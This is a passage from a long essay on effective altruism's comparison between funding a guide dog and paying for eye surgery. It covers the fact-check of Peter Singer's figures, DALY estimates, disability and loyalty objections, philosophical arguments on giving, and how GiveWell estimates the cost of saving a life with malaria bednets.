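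Singer answered in the comments. He regretted saying "cure" when he meant "prevent", and said that in talks he usually gave a range of 400 to 1,600 cases prevented per dog, but that the point would be just as strong with 400, "or even 40". The fact-checker replied that there was no basis for claiming even 40. Singer then admitted he had not checked Ord's claims thoroughly enough and instead cited GiveWell's new cataract estimate, which gave exactly 40. He also accepted that it might be better not to use blindness as an example until GiveWell finished its investigation.

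The best defence of the trachoma figures came from Bernadette Young, a doctor specialising in infectious diseases, who disclosed in the thread that she is married to Ord. She argued that the errors GiveWell had found in DCP2's deworming estimate were no reason to distrust a different chapter, which took its price directly from a published study. She also thought the fact-checker had confused trachoma, which often does no lasting harm, with trichiasis, which frequently damages the cornea. A colleague who had treated trichiasis in Ghana told her that it always causes blindness. Without solid epidemiological data, Young preferred to allow for several operations per case of blindness prevented, and thought the true number was nearer two than ten. She was comfortable with a figure of about $100, roughly five times Ord's $18.50, to allow for treating five patients for each one saved from blindness.

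The fact-checker accepted much of this and added a note to the top of the post saying that Singer's claim was not nearly as inaccurate as the post had made it seem. Young's $100 is close to $120, the bottom of GiveWell's range, so the two sides mostly disagreed about the share of patients who would go blind. Young is a clinician, so her view of that share deserves some weight. But the $7.14 figure behind her estimate dates from 2001, and she said she hadn't checked whether any organisation delivers the operation at that cost.

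Later patients may also cost more to reach. The number of people needing trichiasis surgery fell from 7.6 million in 2002 to 2 million in 2020, according to World Health Organization figures reported by the charity Sightsavers (2020). Those who remain may well live in the places hardest for health workers to serve.

The fact-checker also pointed out that at $100, trachoma surgery would be much more cost-effective than the charities GiveWell recommends, which is another reason to be wary of that figure. If an operation prevents blindness that would have started at 40 and lasted 20 years, it averts 3.9 DALYs, using the disability weight of 0.195 that the Global Burden of Disease study gave blindness in 2010. At $100 per operation, that is 39 DALYs per $1,000, compared with about 6 for bednets. So either GiveWell had missed something several times better than bednets, or $100 was too low.

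GiveWell may have overlooked the pain that trichiasis surgery relieves. It set the surgery aside before estimating its cost-effectiveness, because it found little evidence about patients' long-term outcomes. When a reader asked in 2017 whether it had taken the pain of trichiasis into account, a staff member replied that it probably should have, and that it wasn't clear the decision had been right. None of the estimates in the table includes the value of relief from that pain, which a guide dog can't provide.

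### Why some advocates dropped the example

People who ran introductory talks gave several reasons in the comments for leaving the comparison out. One had found that it put newcomers off. Another had run a university workshop on how shaky such figures were, and some members felt afterward that they had first heard about the movement through false advertising. Several thought that audiences heard the example as a slight on disabled people, an objection that would hold even if the figures were accurate.

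Others wanted to keep Singer's example. One commenter said it had first drawn them to the movement and that they had since been giving at least 10% of their income. Another argued that a TED talk is meant to show people that cost-effectiveness matters, and that the gap between guide dogs and preventing blindness is huge on any of the estimates. The fact-checker thought this reasoning was dangerous because anyone can use unchecked numbers to defend a conclusion they already hold.

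Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours offered Singer some replacements, and Kaufman's later post lists much the same ones:

- An American graduate earns about 100 times as much as the people who receive cash from the charity GiveDirectly.
- Rich governments will often spend over $1 million to save one citizen's life, when bednets could save one for about $7,500, GiveWell's figure at the time.
- The British health service funds most treatments that cost less than £20,000 per QALY, when a few hundred dollars can still buy one in a poor country.

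These comparisons are easier to source, but one commenter noticed that, unlike the guide dog example, none of them names a charity that donors support and that does less good for the money. The guide dog example also doesn't require the audience to accept any claim about how much an extra dollar matters to someone poor.

Kaufman's main reason for dropping the comparison is practical. If a speaker says a donor can restore someone's sight for a tiny fraction of the price of a guide dog, somebody will ask where to send the money, and the speaker won't have a good answer.

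### No recommended charity for eye surgery

GiveWell has tried more than once to work out what it costs to prevent blindness. Surgery charities were advertising cataract operations for about $25 each. People had also shown GiveWell calculations implying that the Fred Hollows Foundation, which pays for cataract and trachoma surgery, prevented or cured a case of blindness for every $20 to $60. In *Preventing blindness*, GiveWell objected that the cost of an operation doesn't account for how badly the patient would have seen without it.

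GiveWell also couldn't tell whether donations led to more operations. If a country is short of eye surgeons, extra money may not help. Many of the organisations it spoke to were training surgeons, supporting hospitals or encouraging people to use existing services, rather than paying for operations directly. In 2017 it asked IDinsight, a research organisation, to help it find a cataract charity whose effects they could measure. After conversations with 17 organisations, it concluded that finding out how many extra operations each one caused would be too costly, and in 2018 it paused the work.

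None of the four top charities on GiveWell's September 2025 list provides eye surgery. Long before the fact check, Giving What We Can rated eye surgery charities as less cost-effective than bednets and advised donors to consider other kinds of programme, on a research page it last updated in or before 2012. For several years, it therefore used eye surgery to attract donors while advising them to give to something else.

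The movement's funders support some research on sight. In May 2024 GiveWell made a grant, *London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine — RCT of Eyeglass Provision*, for a randomised trial of reading glasses for adults aged 35 to 65. In October 2024 Open Philanthropy gave $879,136 for *Sightsavers — Trachoma Treatment Research*, a trial in Ethiopia of adding the drug ivermectin to the usual mass treatment for trachoma.

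### What a guide dog does for its owner

So far, each guide dog owner has counted as one person helped, regardless of how much the dog helps or for how long. Most guide dog schools describe the benefit as mobility. A dog steers its owner around obstacles and can refuse a command that would lead them into danger. Owners often say they travel faster and more safely than they did with a cane.

Research on whether guide dogs improve their owners' lives overall is thin and inconsistent. *Many Pros and a Little Cons*, a study of people with their first guide dog, summarises it. In a British study, a dog could improve its owner's quality of life, while people on the waiting list reported a decline over six months. A Danish provider's report described a greater sense of freedom, more energy and more safety in traffic. The Austrian study *Perceptions on Health Benefits of Guide Dog Ownership in an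 Austrian Population* used a standard questionnaire to compare blind people with and without a dog, and found no significant difference in quality of life. The owners reported lower medical costs, although not everyone answered that question.

The Austrian result is weak evidence against guide dogs. People choose whether to apply for one, and those who do may differ from those who don't in ways that hide a benefit or make it look as if there is one. General questionnaires may also miss what a dog changes. For example, someone who can now walk to work alone might score much the same on questions about health and housing.

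The nearest thing to good trial evidence is for dogs that help deaf people. *Hearing dogs for people with severe and profound hearing loss* reports a randomised trial that compared people given a dog with people on a waiting list. The dogs improved their owners' mental well-being and daily functioning and reduced their fear and isolation, at least in the short term. The researchers judged hearing dogs good value for public money only if the public sector doesn't pay their full cost. That condition makes sense in countries such as Britain, where donors pay for most assistance dogs.

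Economists have seldom studied guide dogs. The best-known attempt is Wirth and Rein's *The economic costs and benefits of dog guides for the blind* (2008), which surveyed American schools about their costs and estimated how much a dog saves over an eight-year working life by reducing the help its owner needs from relatives and paid carers. A systematic review, *Social interventions to support people with disability*, reports that these savings offset only some of the costs, and lists the lack of any estimate in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) as a major limitation. Wirth and Rein's study therefore can't show how much a dog improves its owner's life, which a comparison with surgery requires.

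### Comparing a dog and surgery in DALYs

The dog's benefit still has an upper limit. With a disability weight of 0.195, a guide dog that removed the entire disability of blindness for eight working years would avert 8 × 0.195 = 1.56 DALYs. Real dogs do less, because they help people get about but don't help them read or recognise a face.

*Certified service dogs* (Lundqvist, Alwin and Levin, 2019), a Swedish model of dogs that assist people with physical disabilities, gives a closer guess of 0.28 QALYs gained over ten years. This may understate the value of a guide dog, because the model compared service dogs with ordinary pets, which have benefits of their own, and the owners weren't blind. For this purpose, a QALY gained is roughly equivalent to a DALY averted.

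GiveWell estimates that cataract surgery averts about 0.16 DALYs a year when it raises someone from blindness or severe impairment to moderate impairment, and that patients live about 12 years after surgery. That is about 1.92 DALYs per patient, or 77 for the 40 people whose sight $40,000 would restore.

| Use of $40,000 | DALYs averted |
|---|---|
| One guide dog, based on the Swedish service dog estimate | 0.28 |
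| One guide dog, if it removed the whole disability for eight years | 1.56 |
| Cataract surgery at $1,000 per person | 77 |

Surgery is 49 times as cost-effective as a guide dog on the most generous estimate for the dog, and about 270 times on the Swedish one. At GiveWell's worst-case price of $1,250 for surgery, the smaller ratio falls to 39. If half of the patients would have had the operation anyway, the ratio of 49 would fall to about 25. Savings on care could halve it again if they covered half the price of the dog, but surgery would still be more than ten times as cost-effective. Extra money may not lead to extra results at guide dog schools either, because a school short of trainers or suitable dogs can't turn a donation into a partnership straight away.

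A guide dog may be cost-effective by the standards rich governments apply to their own health spending, but still far less cost-effective than surgery in a poor country. If a dog averts 1.56 DALYs, each one costs about $26,000 to avert, which is close to what the British health service will pay for a QALY. On the Swedish estimate, each costs about $143,000, far more than the health service would normally accept.

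The disability weight hardly affects this result, because it applies to blindness on both sides, but it matters a great deal when the alternative is saving lives. GiveWell currently estimates that the Against Malaria Foundation saves a life for $5,500. At 30 DALYs per life, $40,000 spent on bednets averts about 220 DALYs, nearly three times as many as cataract surgery. But the 2004 edition of the Global Burden of Disease study gave blindness a weight of 0.60. If the benefit of surgery rose in proportion to that weight, the same money spent on cataracts would avert about 240 DALYs, roughly matching bednets, while a guide dog would avert at most 4.8.

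## Disability, fairness and loyalty as objections to the comparison

Donors could accept all the figures favouring eye surgery and still give to a guide dog school. Some think the comparison insults blind people. Others think they owe more to their neighbours than to strangers, or that they may give their money to whatever cause they like. Other critics doubt that benefit per dollar is the right measure, an objection that applies to many comparisons besides this one.

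### Whether disability weights insult blind people

Arguing that money should prevent blindness rather than pay for guide dogs requires treating blindness as a loss. The disability weight of 0.195 quantifies that loss, and many disabled people hear it as a claim that their lives are worth a fifth less than other people's.

Singer answered the charge of ableism (prejudice against disabled people) in the comments on *Fact checking comparison between trachoma surgeries and guide dogs*. Singer argued that if being blind is no worse than being able to see, there is no reason to provide guide dogs. If blind people are at a disadvantage, Singer continued, it must be better to spare 400 people that disadvantage than to help one person cope a little better, especially when the 400 live in a poor country with far less support.

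Denying that blindness matters would also weaken the case for guide dogs, but disability-rights advocates needn't take that position. Many hold some version of the social model, on which most of the disadvantage of blindness comes from streets, workplaces and websites designed for people who can see. On this view, a guide dog is more like a wheelchair ramp than a medicine, and a blind person can be entitled to one without having anything wrong with them. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes defends a related view, that a physical disability is a difference that need not make someone worse off, leaving aside how other people treat them.

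The social model answers Singer's question about why blind people need dogs, but it doesn't reverse the ranking. A blind farmer in a village with no pavements, pension or screen reader faces more of the disadvantage the model describes than a blind person in London does. Barnes also accepts that it is usually wrong to make a sighted person blind, because losing a sense means rebuilding a life without it, even if the new life is as good as the old one. The same reasoning supports preventing blindness, and trichiasis also causes years of pain before it causes blindness.

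The weights themselves have been disputed for longer. In the 1990s, researchers on the first Global Burden of Disease study asked panels of health workers to choose between prolonging the lives of healthy people and the lives of disabled people. A weight of 0.6, the figure for blindness before the 2010 edition, implied that an extra year for 1,000 healthy people was worth as much as an extra year for 2,500 blind people. Since 2010, researchers have instead asked members of the public which of two people, each described in a sentence or two, is healthier. They present the weights as measures of lost health, not of how well a life is going. That is an improvement, but a funder who ranks programmes by DALYs still uses the weights to decide who gets help. Most respondents have also never lived with the conditions, and disabled people tend to rate their own lives higher than outsiders expect.

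The philosopher John Harris raised a more serious problem in 1987, now known as "double jeopardy". Suppose a hospital can save only one of two patients and chooses by counting QALYs. A disabled patient's remaining years score less, so someone who has already had the bad luck to be disabled is also less likely to be saved. Singer and three colleagues replied in 1995 that people who didn't know whether they would be disabled would choose the QALY rule, because it favours the lives they would most want to go on living. American officials have mostly sided with the critics. In 1992 the federal government rejected Oregon's plan to ration health care for poor people by a ranked list of treatments, saying the ranking undervalued disabled people's lives. Since 2010, federal law has barred Medicare from using a cost-per-QALY threshold in coverage decisions.

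Double jeopardy doesn't arise in the guide dog comparison, because nobody in it has to choose between saving a blind person's life and a sighted person's. Analysts who use DALYs also normally give a bednet the same credit whether the child it saves is blind or sighted. A lower weight for blindness, which some advocates would find more respectful, would make guide dogs and surgery look worse beside bednets and so move money away from help for blind people.

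### People no surgeon can help

The disability objection is also about people who are already blind. One commenter on the fact check, trying to state the objection as strongly as possible, wrote that some listeners will conclude that helping people live fulfilling lives while blind is a less worthy cause than "fixing" them. Singer couldn't see the difficulty, and asked whether a blind person offered a choice between sight and a guide dog would really struggle to choose.

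That reply works for one person choosing on their own behalf. But the money would restore other people's sight, so the dog's future owner is being asked to go without for the benefit of strangers. Another commenter thought the example offends people because taking help away from one person for the sake of others ought to look like a hard decision, and a short talk makes it look easy. The commenter preferred examples in which the speaker or the listener gives something up, such as Singer's pond, where the rescuer ruins their shoes.

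Another commenter in the thread objected that blind people in rich countries don't suffer discrimination, while the extreme poor often do. The first claim is hard to believe, since many blind adults struggle to get hired. The second is fair, because both groups are disadvantaged and the poorer one has less public support.

The charge that effective altruists abandon blind people is too broad. Their ranking favours many blind people over others, because cataract surgery restores sight to people who are already blind. It leaves out people whose blindness surgery cannot treat. In rich countries, where health services already remove most cataracts, these probably include nearly everyone who applies for a guide dog.

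Gabriel supports the objectors' case with an example in which a donor can fund one of two national plans against HIV. One spends everything on condoms, which prevent more harm per dollar. The other spends 90% on condoms and 10% on antiretroviral drugs for people already infected. Effective altruists will tend to choose the first plan, yet most governments and affected populations have refused to leave infected people untreated. Gabriel suggests that people may prefer to live in a society where they can hope for treatment if they fall ill, even if it treats fewer people overall, and that DALYs don't measure the value of this hope.

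A country where anyone who goes blind can expect help getting around offers the same kind of reassurance, even to the many people who will never need that help. Of the objections in this debate, this one comes closest to defending guide dogs in particular. Still, it supports keeping some provision, perhaps a tenth of the budget as in Gabriel's second plan, and British donors already give Guide Dogs over £140 million a year. It supports helping incurably blind people in poor countries at least as strongly, since many of them have never been trained to use a cane, but the usual comparison leaves that option out.

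A critic quoted in the same thread said Singer had set up a false choice, because people can fund both guide dogs and medical prevention. Rich countries could easily afford both, but a donor with $40,000 can't spend the same money on each. In his TED talk, Singer acknowledged that providing a guide dog is a good thing to do before asking what else the money could buy.

### Loyalty to a community or a cause

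People who prefer to help those near them can point to a long tradition in moral philosophy. In 2023 Carol Adams, Alice Crary and Lori Gruen edited a book of essays against effective altruism and named impartiality as one of the movement's central commitments. They think impartiality conflicts with the ethics of care, a feminist approach that starts from relationships and attention to particular people.

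The philosopher Richard Pettigrew disagrees in a *Review of The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does*. He gives to charities that GiveWell recommends but thinks the movement's turn to longtermism was wrong-headed. He argues that effective altruists need donors to accept only that they should give away some of their income and that bednets are a better use of it than the local community centre. People can accept both and still give their own community much more weight than strangers, because a large benefit to strangers can easily outweigh a small benefit to the community even then.

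If surgery abroad does 49 times as much good per dollar as a guide dog at home, loyalty would justify funding the dog only if the donor valued a compatriot's health more than about 49 times as much as a foreigner's. Most people who say that charity begins at home probably don't mean to favor compatriots that much.

Some defenders of partiality think loyalty can be a reason to refuse this calculation. Adams gives the example of Singer's mother, who had Alzheimer's disease. Singer spent a large amount on her care. When an interviewer asked in 1999 how this fitted with Singer's principles, Singer said it probably wasn't the best use of the money. Adams thinks Singer was plainly right to pay and wrong to disown the decision afterwards.

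Pettigrew, whose grandmother spent ten years in a nursing home, takes the value of good care seriously but calculates that at £800 a week it costs about £200,000 over five years. Effective altruists estimate that this sum could prevent the deaths of fifty children. Pettigrew allows that Singer may have been permitted to spend it, but thinks anyone who knew the figures would hesitate. In Pettigrew's experience, effective altruists aren't cold towards their families. They feel more distress about strangers than most people do, and when sympathy extends to everyone who suffers, they need some way of deciding whom to help.

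Bernard Williams made a related objection to utilitarianism, the view that people should always do whatever produces the most well-being. Pettigrew follows a reading of the objection on which a utilitarian can never commit unconditionally to anything else, including a promise to look after a relative. This might not matter if people rarely had to choose between a relative and fifty strangers, but rich people face that choice constantly because the world is so unequal and saving a life costs so little. Pettigrew concedes that this may count against utilitarianism, but adds that care ethics has a problem too, because when a wealthy person's circle consists mostly of other wealthy people, looking after them keeps the inequality going.

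The case of Singer's mother doesn't transfer well to guide dogs, because Singer had a lifelong relationship with her, while most people who give to a guide dog school will never meet the person who gets the dog. Loyalty is a reason to give for someone whose father relied on a guide dog or who raised a puppy for the school. Fellow citizens may also have special claims, but philosophers often base those claims on shared taxes and laws, which makes them a better argument for public funding of guide dogs than for private gifts. Loyalty also supports any charity that a donor has ties to, so it could justify a gift to a village hall from a British donor with no connection to blindness, or a gift of bednets from a donor with family in Malawi.

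### One rescuer and two children

Theron Pummer's *Whether and Where to Give* (2016) argues that although donors are allowed to keep their money, it doesn't follow that they may give it to whichever charity they like. Pummer reports that about half of the three hundred or more people asked had found it plausible that it does follow. The paper opens with Ord's trachoma version of the guide dog example, but its argument requires only a large difference in how much good the charities do.

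In Pummer's main example, one runaway train is heading for a stranger and another is heading for a hundred strangers. You can stop either train, but not both, by putting your arm on the track, and you will lose the arm. That sacrifice is big enough that you may choose to save no one. But if you do decide to give up the arm, it seems wrong to save the one and let the hundred die. Pummer concludes that it is wrong to do something much worse than an available alternative if the alternative requires no greater sacrifice from you and everything else is equal.

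People own their money, which might explain why a person may keep $1,000 instead of giving it away. But if the $1,000 could save either one stranger or a hundred, as in an example from Pummer, ownership seems a poor reason for letting ninety-nine more people die.

"Cost" in this argument includes damage to a donor's projects, relationships and personal concerns, as well as lost money or comfort. So Pummer thinks you may well be allowed to choose a charity that is close to your heart, as one fighting blindness might be, even if it does slightly less good than the best alternative. A small preference isn't enough, though. If saving the hundred meant losing your arm and also getting a mild sore throat, saving only the one would still be wrong. Pummer finds the principle less convincing as the extra cost to the donor rises, and makes exceptions for people who are very badly off or have already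 sacrificed a great deal.

On Pummer's account of causes, someone who cares about fighting blindness gives up little by switching from one blindness charity to another, so it is wrong for them to choose one that does much less good. A donor who says "I give to guide dogs because I care about blindness" has therefore given a reason to fund cataract operations instead. To justify funding a guide dog, the donor would have to care specifically about blind people nearby, or about the dogs, enough that switching would be a real loss. Even then, Pummer points out, donors can split their money, and the attachment may justify giving only part of it to guide dogs.

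The conditional duty has an awkward consequence, which Joe Horton called the "all or nothing problem" in 2017. Two children are about to be crushed by a collapsing building. You can do nothing, save one child at the cost of both your arms, or save both children at the same cost. Horton's puzzle is that two plausible claims seem to lead to an implausible one:

1. You may do nothing, because saving either child would cost you your arms.
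2. It is wrong to save only one child, because saving both would cost you no more.
3. So you ought to save neither child rather than save only one.

If you dislike one of the children and are willing to save only the other, Claim 3 implies that you should let both die. Applied to charity, it implies that someone willing to fund only a guide dog should keep the money.

Horton's solution is to drop claim 1 for anyone willing to make the sacrifice. If you would give up your arms for one child, you can't cite your arms as a reason for not saving two. You ought to save both or, failing that, one. In *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (2019), Pummer finds this odd. If two people both stand by, one of whom was willing to help but kept hesitating while the other never considered it, only the first has done wrong on Horton's view. It would also follow that nobody who makes a sacrifice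 for others goes beyond their duty, because being willing to make the sacrifice makes it a duty.

Pummer instead keeps both claims and rejects the step from them to claim 3. That step relies on a rule that if one option is permissible and another is wrong, you should take the permissible one. The rule works when the options are to say something nice, something nasty or nothing at all. But suppose that by dropping to your death in a pit of red-hot coals, you can save either a hundred children or the same hundred and another child's foot. You don't have to jump, but it would be wrong to jump and save only the hundred. Yet it would be absurd to say that someone who won't save the foot should let the hundred children die. Pummer concludes that if you aren't going to do the best thing, you are permitted to do the next best.

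*Something Is Okay!*, a later paper in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, gives a simpler answer by rejecting claim 2. It argues that people may go part of the way towards helping others without going all the way, and that this counts against the idea that anyone who does good should do what is best. This view would permit saving one child when saving two requires exactly the same sacrifice, which many people will find hard to accept.

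These philosophers disagree about whether a gift to a guide dog school is wrong when the donor could easily have paid for surgery instead. None of them wants to tell a donor who will give only to guide dogs to keep the money. Pummer also considers the worry that calling such gifts wrong will make people stop giving. Whether that would reduce the total good done depends on how many donors stop and how much more good the others do by switching. If 97 of a hundred guide dog donors stopped giving and the other three switched to a charity that does 49 times as much good, the total would rise by almost half, though the blind people waiting for dogs would be worse off.

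### Whether giving is like a rescue

Jeff McMahan, a philosopher who supports effective altruism, doubts that rescue cases apply to ordinary giving. *Doing Good and Doing the Best* (McMahan, 2018) starts with Leona Helmsley, a hotel owner who died leaving between $3 billion and $8 billion, most of it to a trust whose first purpose was the care of dogs. McMahan thinks Helmsley had no moral right to most of this fortune, but asks what she was free to do with the part that was morally hers.

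Shelly Kagan argued in 1989 that someone who runs into a burning building, finds a child and a caged bird, and can carry only one of them must take the child, even though they could have stayed outside. McMahan agrees, because by then the rescuer has already taken the risk, and saving the child adds no more. But if the child is near one entrance and the bird near another, and there is time to use only one, the rescuer has to choose before taking any risk. There is then no point at which they can save the child without further risk. McMahan argues that most giving is like this second case, because donors choose a charity before they part with the money. If so, Helmsley was allowed to choose the dogs, and a donor is allowed to choose a guide dog school.

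Pummer's train example is a problem for this argument, because the rescuer there also has to pick a track before losing the arm, and saving one person instead of a hundred still looks wrong. McMahan admits to finding it counterintuitive that a rescuer could permissibly choose the bird's entrance. McMahan eventually suggests, without being sure the idea is coherent, that some acts are wrong but not impermissible. On this view, people ought to do something better instead, but these acts are still better than some that are allowed. McMahan thinks effective altruism could also be defended by arguing that morality demands much more of rich people than they think, so that fewer gifts are optional.

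If donors are free to give as they please, they may fund guide dogs, bednets or opera houses, so that freedom can't show that guide dogs are a good choice. Pummer's duty permits fewer choices but doesn't require donors to find the single best charity. Many causes are hard to compare, and there may be only an "upper set" of charities that are roughly as good as one another. A donor could then choose freely between bednets and vitamin A supplements, but would not be free to choose a guide dog school instead.

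### Rights, institutions and what can be measured

The justice critics object to the method itself. Gabriel offers several cases in which it seems to give the wrong answer. In one, a donor can share money equally between two villages or give it all to one of them for a slightly larger total benefit. In another, the donor can help literate men in cities, who will escape poverty more easily, or illiterate widows and disabled people in the countryside, who need help more but gain less from it. In a third, campaigners want safety laws for dangerous factories, but the laws would mean fewer jobs. A donor who cares only about total welfare picks the single village and the urban men, and turns down the campaign. Gabriel thinks this reasoning leaves out equality, the priority of the worst off, and workers' right not to be maimed so that others can earn more.

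*Against 'Effective Altruism'* discusses what economists and political theorists call the institutional critique, which holds that effective altruists are best at measuring the short-term results of single programmes and so overlook coordinated efforts to change the laws and markets that cause the suffering. Crary again uses animal charities as the example. In 2019, six of the eight farm-animal groups that one evaluator in the movement rated most highly were mainly seeking better conditions within industrial farming. Crary contrasts them with vegan groups that work through churches and local markets in Black and Brown neighbourhoods, whose results are harder to count. In a 2015 review of a book by MacAskill, Amia Srinivasan similarly argued that the movement speaks to individuals with money to spend and says little about the institutions that made them rich.

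Effective altruists usually reply that they can count institutional change too. In *Effective altruism*, Halstead, Schubert and colleagues (2017) argue that Gabriel treats the movement as utilitarianism plus randomised trials and DALYs, when it is broader in its ethics, causes and methods. Gabriel had anticipated some of this criticism, describing the target as a "thick" version of effective altruism that not every member accepts. Gabriel also suggested that evaluators could use equality and priority to break ties, give extra weight to benefits for the worst off, and check whether the programmes they recommend violate anyone's rights, and noted that Open Philanthropy had already judged campaigning for American prison reform to be cost-effective.

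Crary thinks these repairs miss the deeper problem. Crary draws on Philippa Foot and other philosophers who worked at Oxford after the Second World War to argue that recognising what matters morally takes a trained sensitivity to the situation, so people can't do it from a detached standpoint. Sometimes the right act promotes other people's welfare and sometimes it gives them what they are owed, and the two don't add up to one overall sum of "good". Crary concludes that there is no such thing as doing the most good.

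The objection is deep, but it supports funding guide dogs less than it seems to. Crary accepts that promoting others' welfare is sometimes the right aim. When it is, a donor still needs to know which of two gifts will help more people, and more deeply, which is the question the guide dog comparison is meant to answer. Crary could reply that blind people are owed mobility as a matter of justice. But then the duty to provide it presumably falls on their governments, and blind people in poor countries are owed it too.

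Pettigrew's response to the justice critics is more sympathetic. People who live in a community often know what will work there, and Pettigrew thinks effective altruists should listen to them more, but not treat their knowledge as a substitute for evidence. Pettigrew also finds the movement somewhat paternalistic, because its researchers put much more effort into maximising QALYs than into asking people what they want. There are exceptions. GiveWell long recommended GiveDirectly, which gives poor families cash to spend as they choose, and helped pay for a survey in Ghana and Kenya on how poor people weigh saving lives against raising incomes.

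Effective altruists often say that they can't change the whole social system. Pettigrew replies that by their own reasoning they don't need to be sure of succeeding, because they recommend whatever has the highest expected value (the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability). Longtermists already use this reasoning to justify projects that change the odds of a good future very slightly, and revolutionaries can do the same. Revolutions can go terribly wrong, but so can a long human future, and Pettigrew doubts that the evidence determines a single correct probability for either. Pettigrew thinks effective altruists should study small communities that live by socialist principles, which could supply some of the missing evidence.

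None of these critics has much reason to prefer a guide dog to a bednet. Equality and priority count against the dog, because a blind person in Britain or America is usually better off than a blind person in rural Ethiopia. They can also count against bednets, wherever a costlier programme would reach poorer people. The institutional critics find help like a guide dog too narrow, since it gets one person safely across a street that stays just as dangerous for everyone else who can't see. A donor persuaded by Crary would be more likely to give $40,000 to disabled people campaigning for accessible streets and buses than to pay for a dog or bednets.

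## How strong the evidence is for the recommended health charities

Critics who want effective altruists to spend less on AI often contrast it with "proven interventions", usually bednets. Randomised trials leave little doubt that insecticide-treated nets prevent malaria. The cost of saving a life with them is harder to establish, because GiveWell has to combine the trial results with estimates of prices, death rates and what other funders would have done. GiveWell (2026) calls its cost-effectiveness numbers "extremely rough".

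### From the price of a net to the price of a life

In August 2025 GiveWell approved $9.6 million for the Against Malaria Foundation to run a net campaign in Ituri, a province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). The money pays for shipping and handing out the nets and registering households. GiveWell had already set aside about $10 million to buy the 4.4 million nets, according to *Support for ITN Campaigns in Chad, DRC, Nigeria, and Zambia*. Together, the two sums come to about $4.45 per net.

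Most people who die of malaria are children under five, so GiveWell estimates the cost of protecting one young child with a net. It expects people in Ituri to use about 62% of the nets. For Uganda, GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) estimates that 1.8 people sleep under each net and that 17% of those people are under five. If those figures also hold in Ituri, each net distributed there protects an average of 0.62 × 1.8 × 0.17 = 0.19 young children, and protecting one child costs about $23. GiveWell's own estimate for Ituri is $24.

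The grant covers only delivery, but GiveWell credits each dollar with the average result of a dollar spent on nets and delivery together. GiveWell (2026) sets out the remaining steps:

| Step | Best guess | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Children under five reached | 400,000 | $9.6 million at $24 each |
| Share who would have slept under a net anyway | 24% | Household surveys and judgement |
| Additional children protected | 300,000 | 76% of 400,000 |
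| Years of protection | 1.5 | Studies of how quickly nets wear out |
| Yearly death rate from malaria | 1.1% | Mortality models, surveys and an assumption about indirect deaths |
| Share of those deaths that nets prevent | 50% | Randomised trials, adjusted for present conditions |
| Child deaths averted | 2,500 | 300,000 × 1.5 × 1.1% × 50% |
| Cost per child death averted | $3,800 | $9.6 million ÷ 2,500 |

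GiveWell then adjusts for what these steps leave out. It adds the deaths averted among older people and the higher incomes that protected children may earn as adults. It also adds 53% for other benefits, net of downsides, then subtracts 25% for factors specific to the charity and 4% because another funder might have paid instead. The final estimate is $3,700 per life saved.

At that price, the $40,000 cost of a guide dog would save about 11 lives, or 16 if a dog now costs $60,000. GiveWell's net grants from 2022 to 2024 averaged $5,500 per life saved, which lowers the estimates to 7 and 11.

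What would have happened without the donation matters even more for GiveWell's largest grant. *ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029* (2026) describes the $276 million GiveWell gave the Against Malaria Foundation in May 2026 to buy 92 million nets and help deliver them. GiveWell counts only 46 million of these as additional. It expects that the Global Fund, an international body that finances much of the world's malaria control, would have spent about $115 million buying and delivering nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo without the grant. With the grant, the Global Fund can spend that sum on delivery alone. GiveWell expects the grant to avert 67,000 deaths, at about $4,100 each.

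### What the trials measured and what GiveWell assumes

Few aid programmes have evidence as good as that for bed nets. To estimate the effect of nets, GiveWell relies mainly on a 2018 Cochrane review by Pryce and colleagues of 23 randomised trials. On average, people with nets had 45% fewer cases of malaria. Five of the trials also counted child deaths from any cause, which fell by about 17%.

The trials tested an older type of net that people had to keep treating with insecticide, and mosquitoes have since become more resistant, so the results don't show how well nets work today. In its 2023 report, GiveWell lowered its estimate of the nets' effect by 5% to 30% to account for resistance, depending on the place and the type of net.

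The number of children who would otherwise die is much less certain, because most deaths in the DRC have no reliable record of their cause. GiveWell averages three estimates of the share of children there who die before they turn five, which range from 6.8% to 9.3%. It attributes 35.5% of those deaths directly to malaria, then assumes another 0.57 deaths for each of these, because malaria weakens children who then die of something else. This brings malaria's share of the deaths to 56%.

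GiveWell also estimates 56% for Sierra Leone, but researchers there took tissue samples from 294 children who had died and found that malaria had contributed to 43% of the deaths. If 43% were also right for the DRC, the nets would avert about a quarter fewer deaths than GiveWell expects. GiveWell's staff think the yearly death rate from malaria in Ituri could plausibly be between 0.44% and 1.8%, and the campaign would be about four times as cost-effective at the higher rate as at the lower one.

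The evidence for a gain in later income also comes from outside the trials. GiveWell infers the gain from two studies of past campaigns to eradicate malaria and discounts their results by 70%. This gain still makes up 21% of the Ituri campaign's estimated benefit.

GiveWell has tried to check the model against what happened in the DRC. Provinces hold their net campaigns at different times, so its staff used a 2023–24 household survey to compare children born just after a campaign with children born just before. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* says the campaigns "significantly" reduced the risk of child death, and the page for a podcast episode, *Behind the Analysis*, gives the reduction as around a quarter.

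The announcement adds caveats in its footnotes. Children born in the year after a campaign had 16% lower mortality, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.8 percentage points to a rise of 0.3. The evidence is stronger when the analysts test all the groups born after a campaign together. The result is consistent with GiveWell's model, which implies a fall of at most about 14% in the first year, but is too imprecise to confirm the model. GiveWell has hired an independent researcher to repeat the analysis.

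In 2023 GiveWell's staff looked for faults in their own work on the top charities, and *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* reports how they responded to the mistakes they found. They had assumed that 5% to 10% of people would get mosquito nets without a campaign, but surveys suggested that 25% to 30% of young children would. Correcting this lowered the estimated cost-effectiveness of nets by 20% to 25% but changed no grants. After comparing several sources on death rates, GiveWell decided not to renew a $20 million net campaign in the Nigerian state of Anambra and put over $29 million into malaria programmes in Chad.

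The evidence for the other three top charities varies in strength. Many good trials support malaria medicine, while the case for paying parents to vaccinate their infants relies heavily on one good study of the charity that does it. Results for vitamin A vary between trials, and when GiveWell looked back at a vitamin A grant in Nigeria, it found the programme significantly less cost-effective than it had predicted. The four top charities received only 29% of the money GiveWell directed in 2025, so "proven" is a better description of that minority than of its grants as a whole.

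### Weighing lives against income

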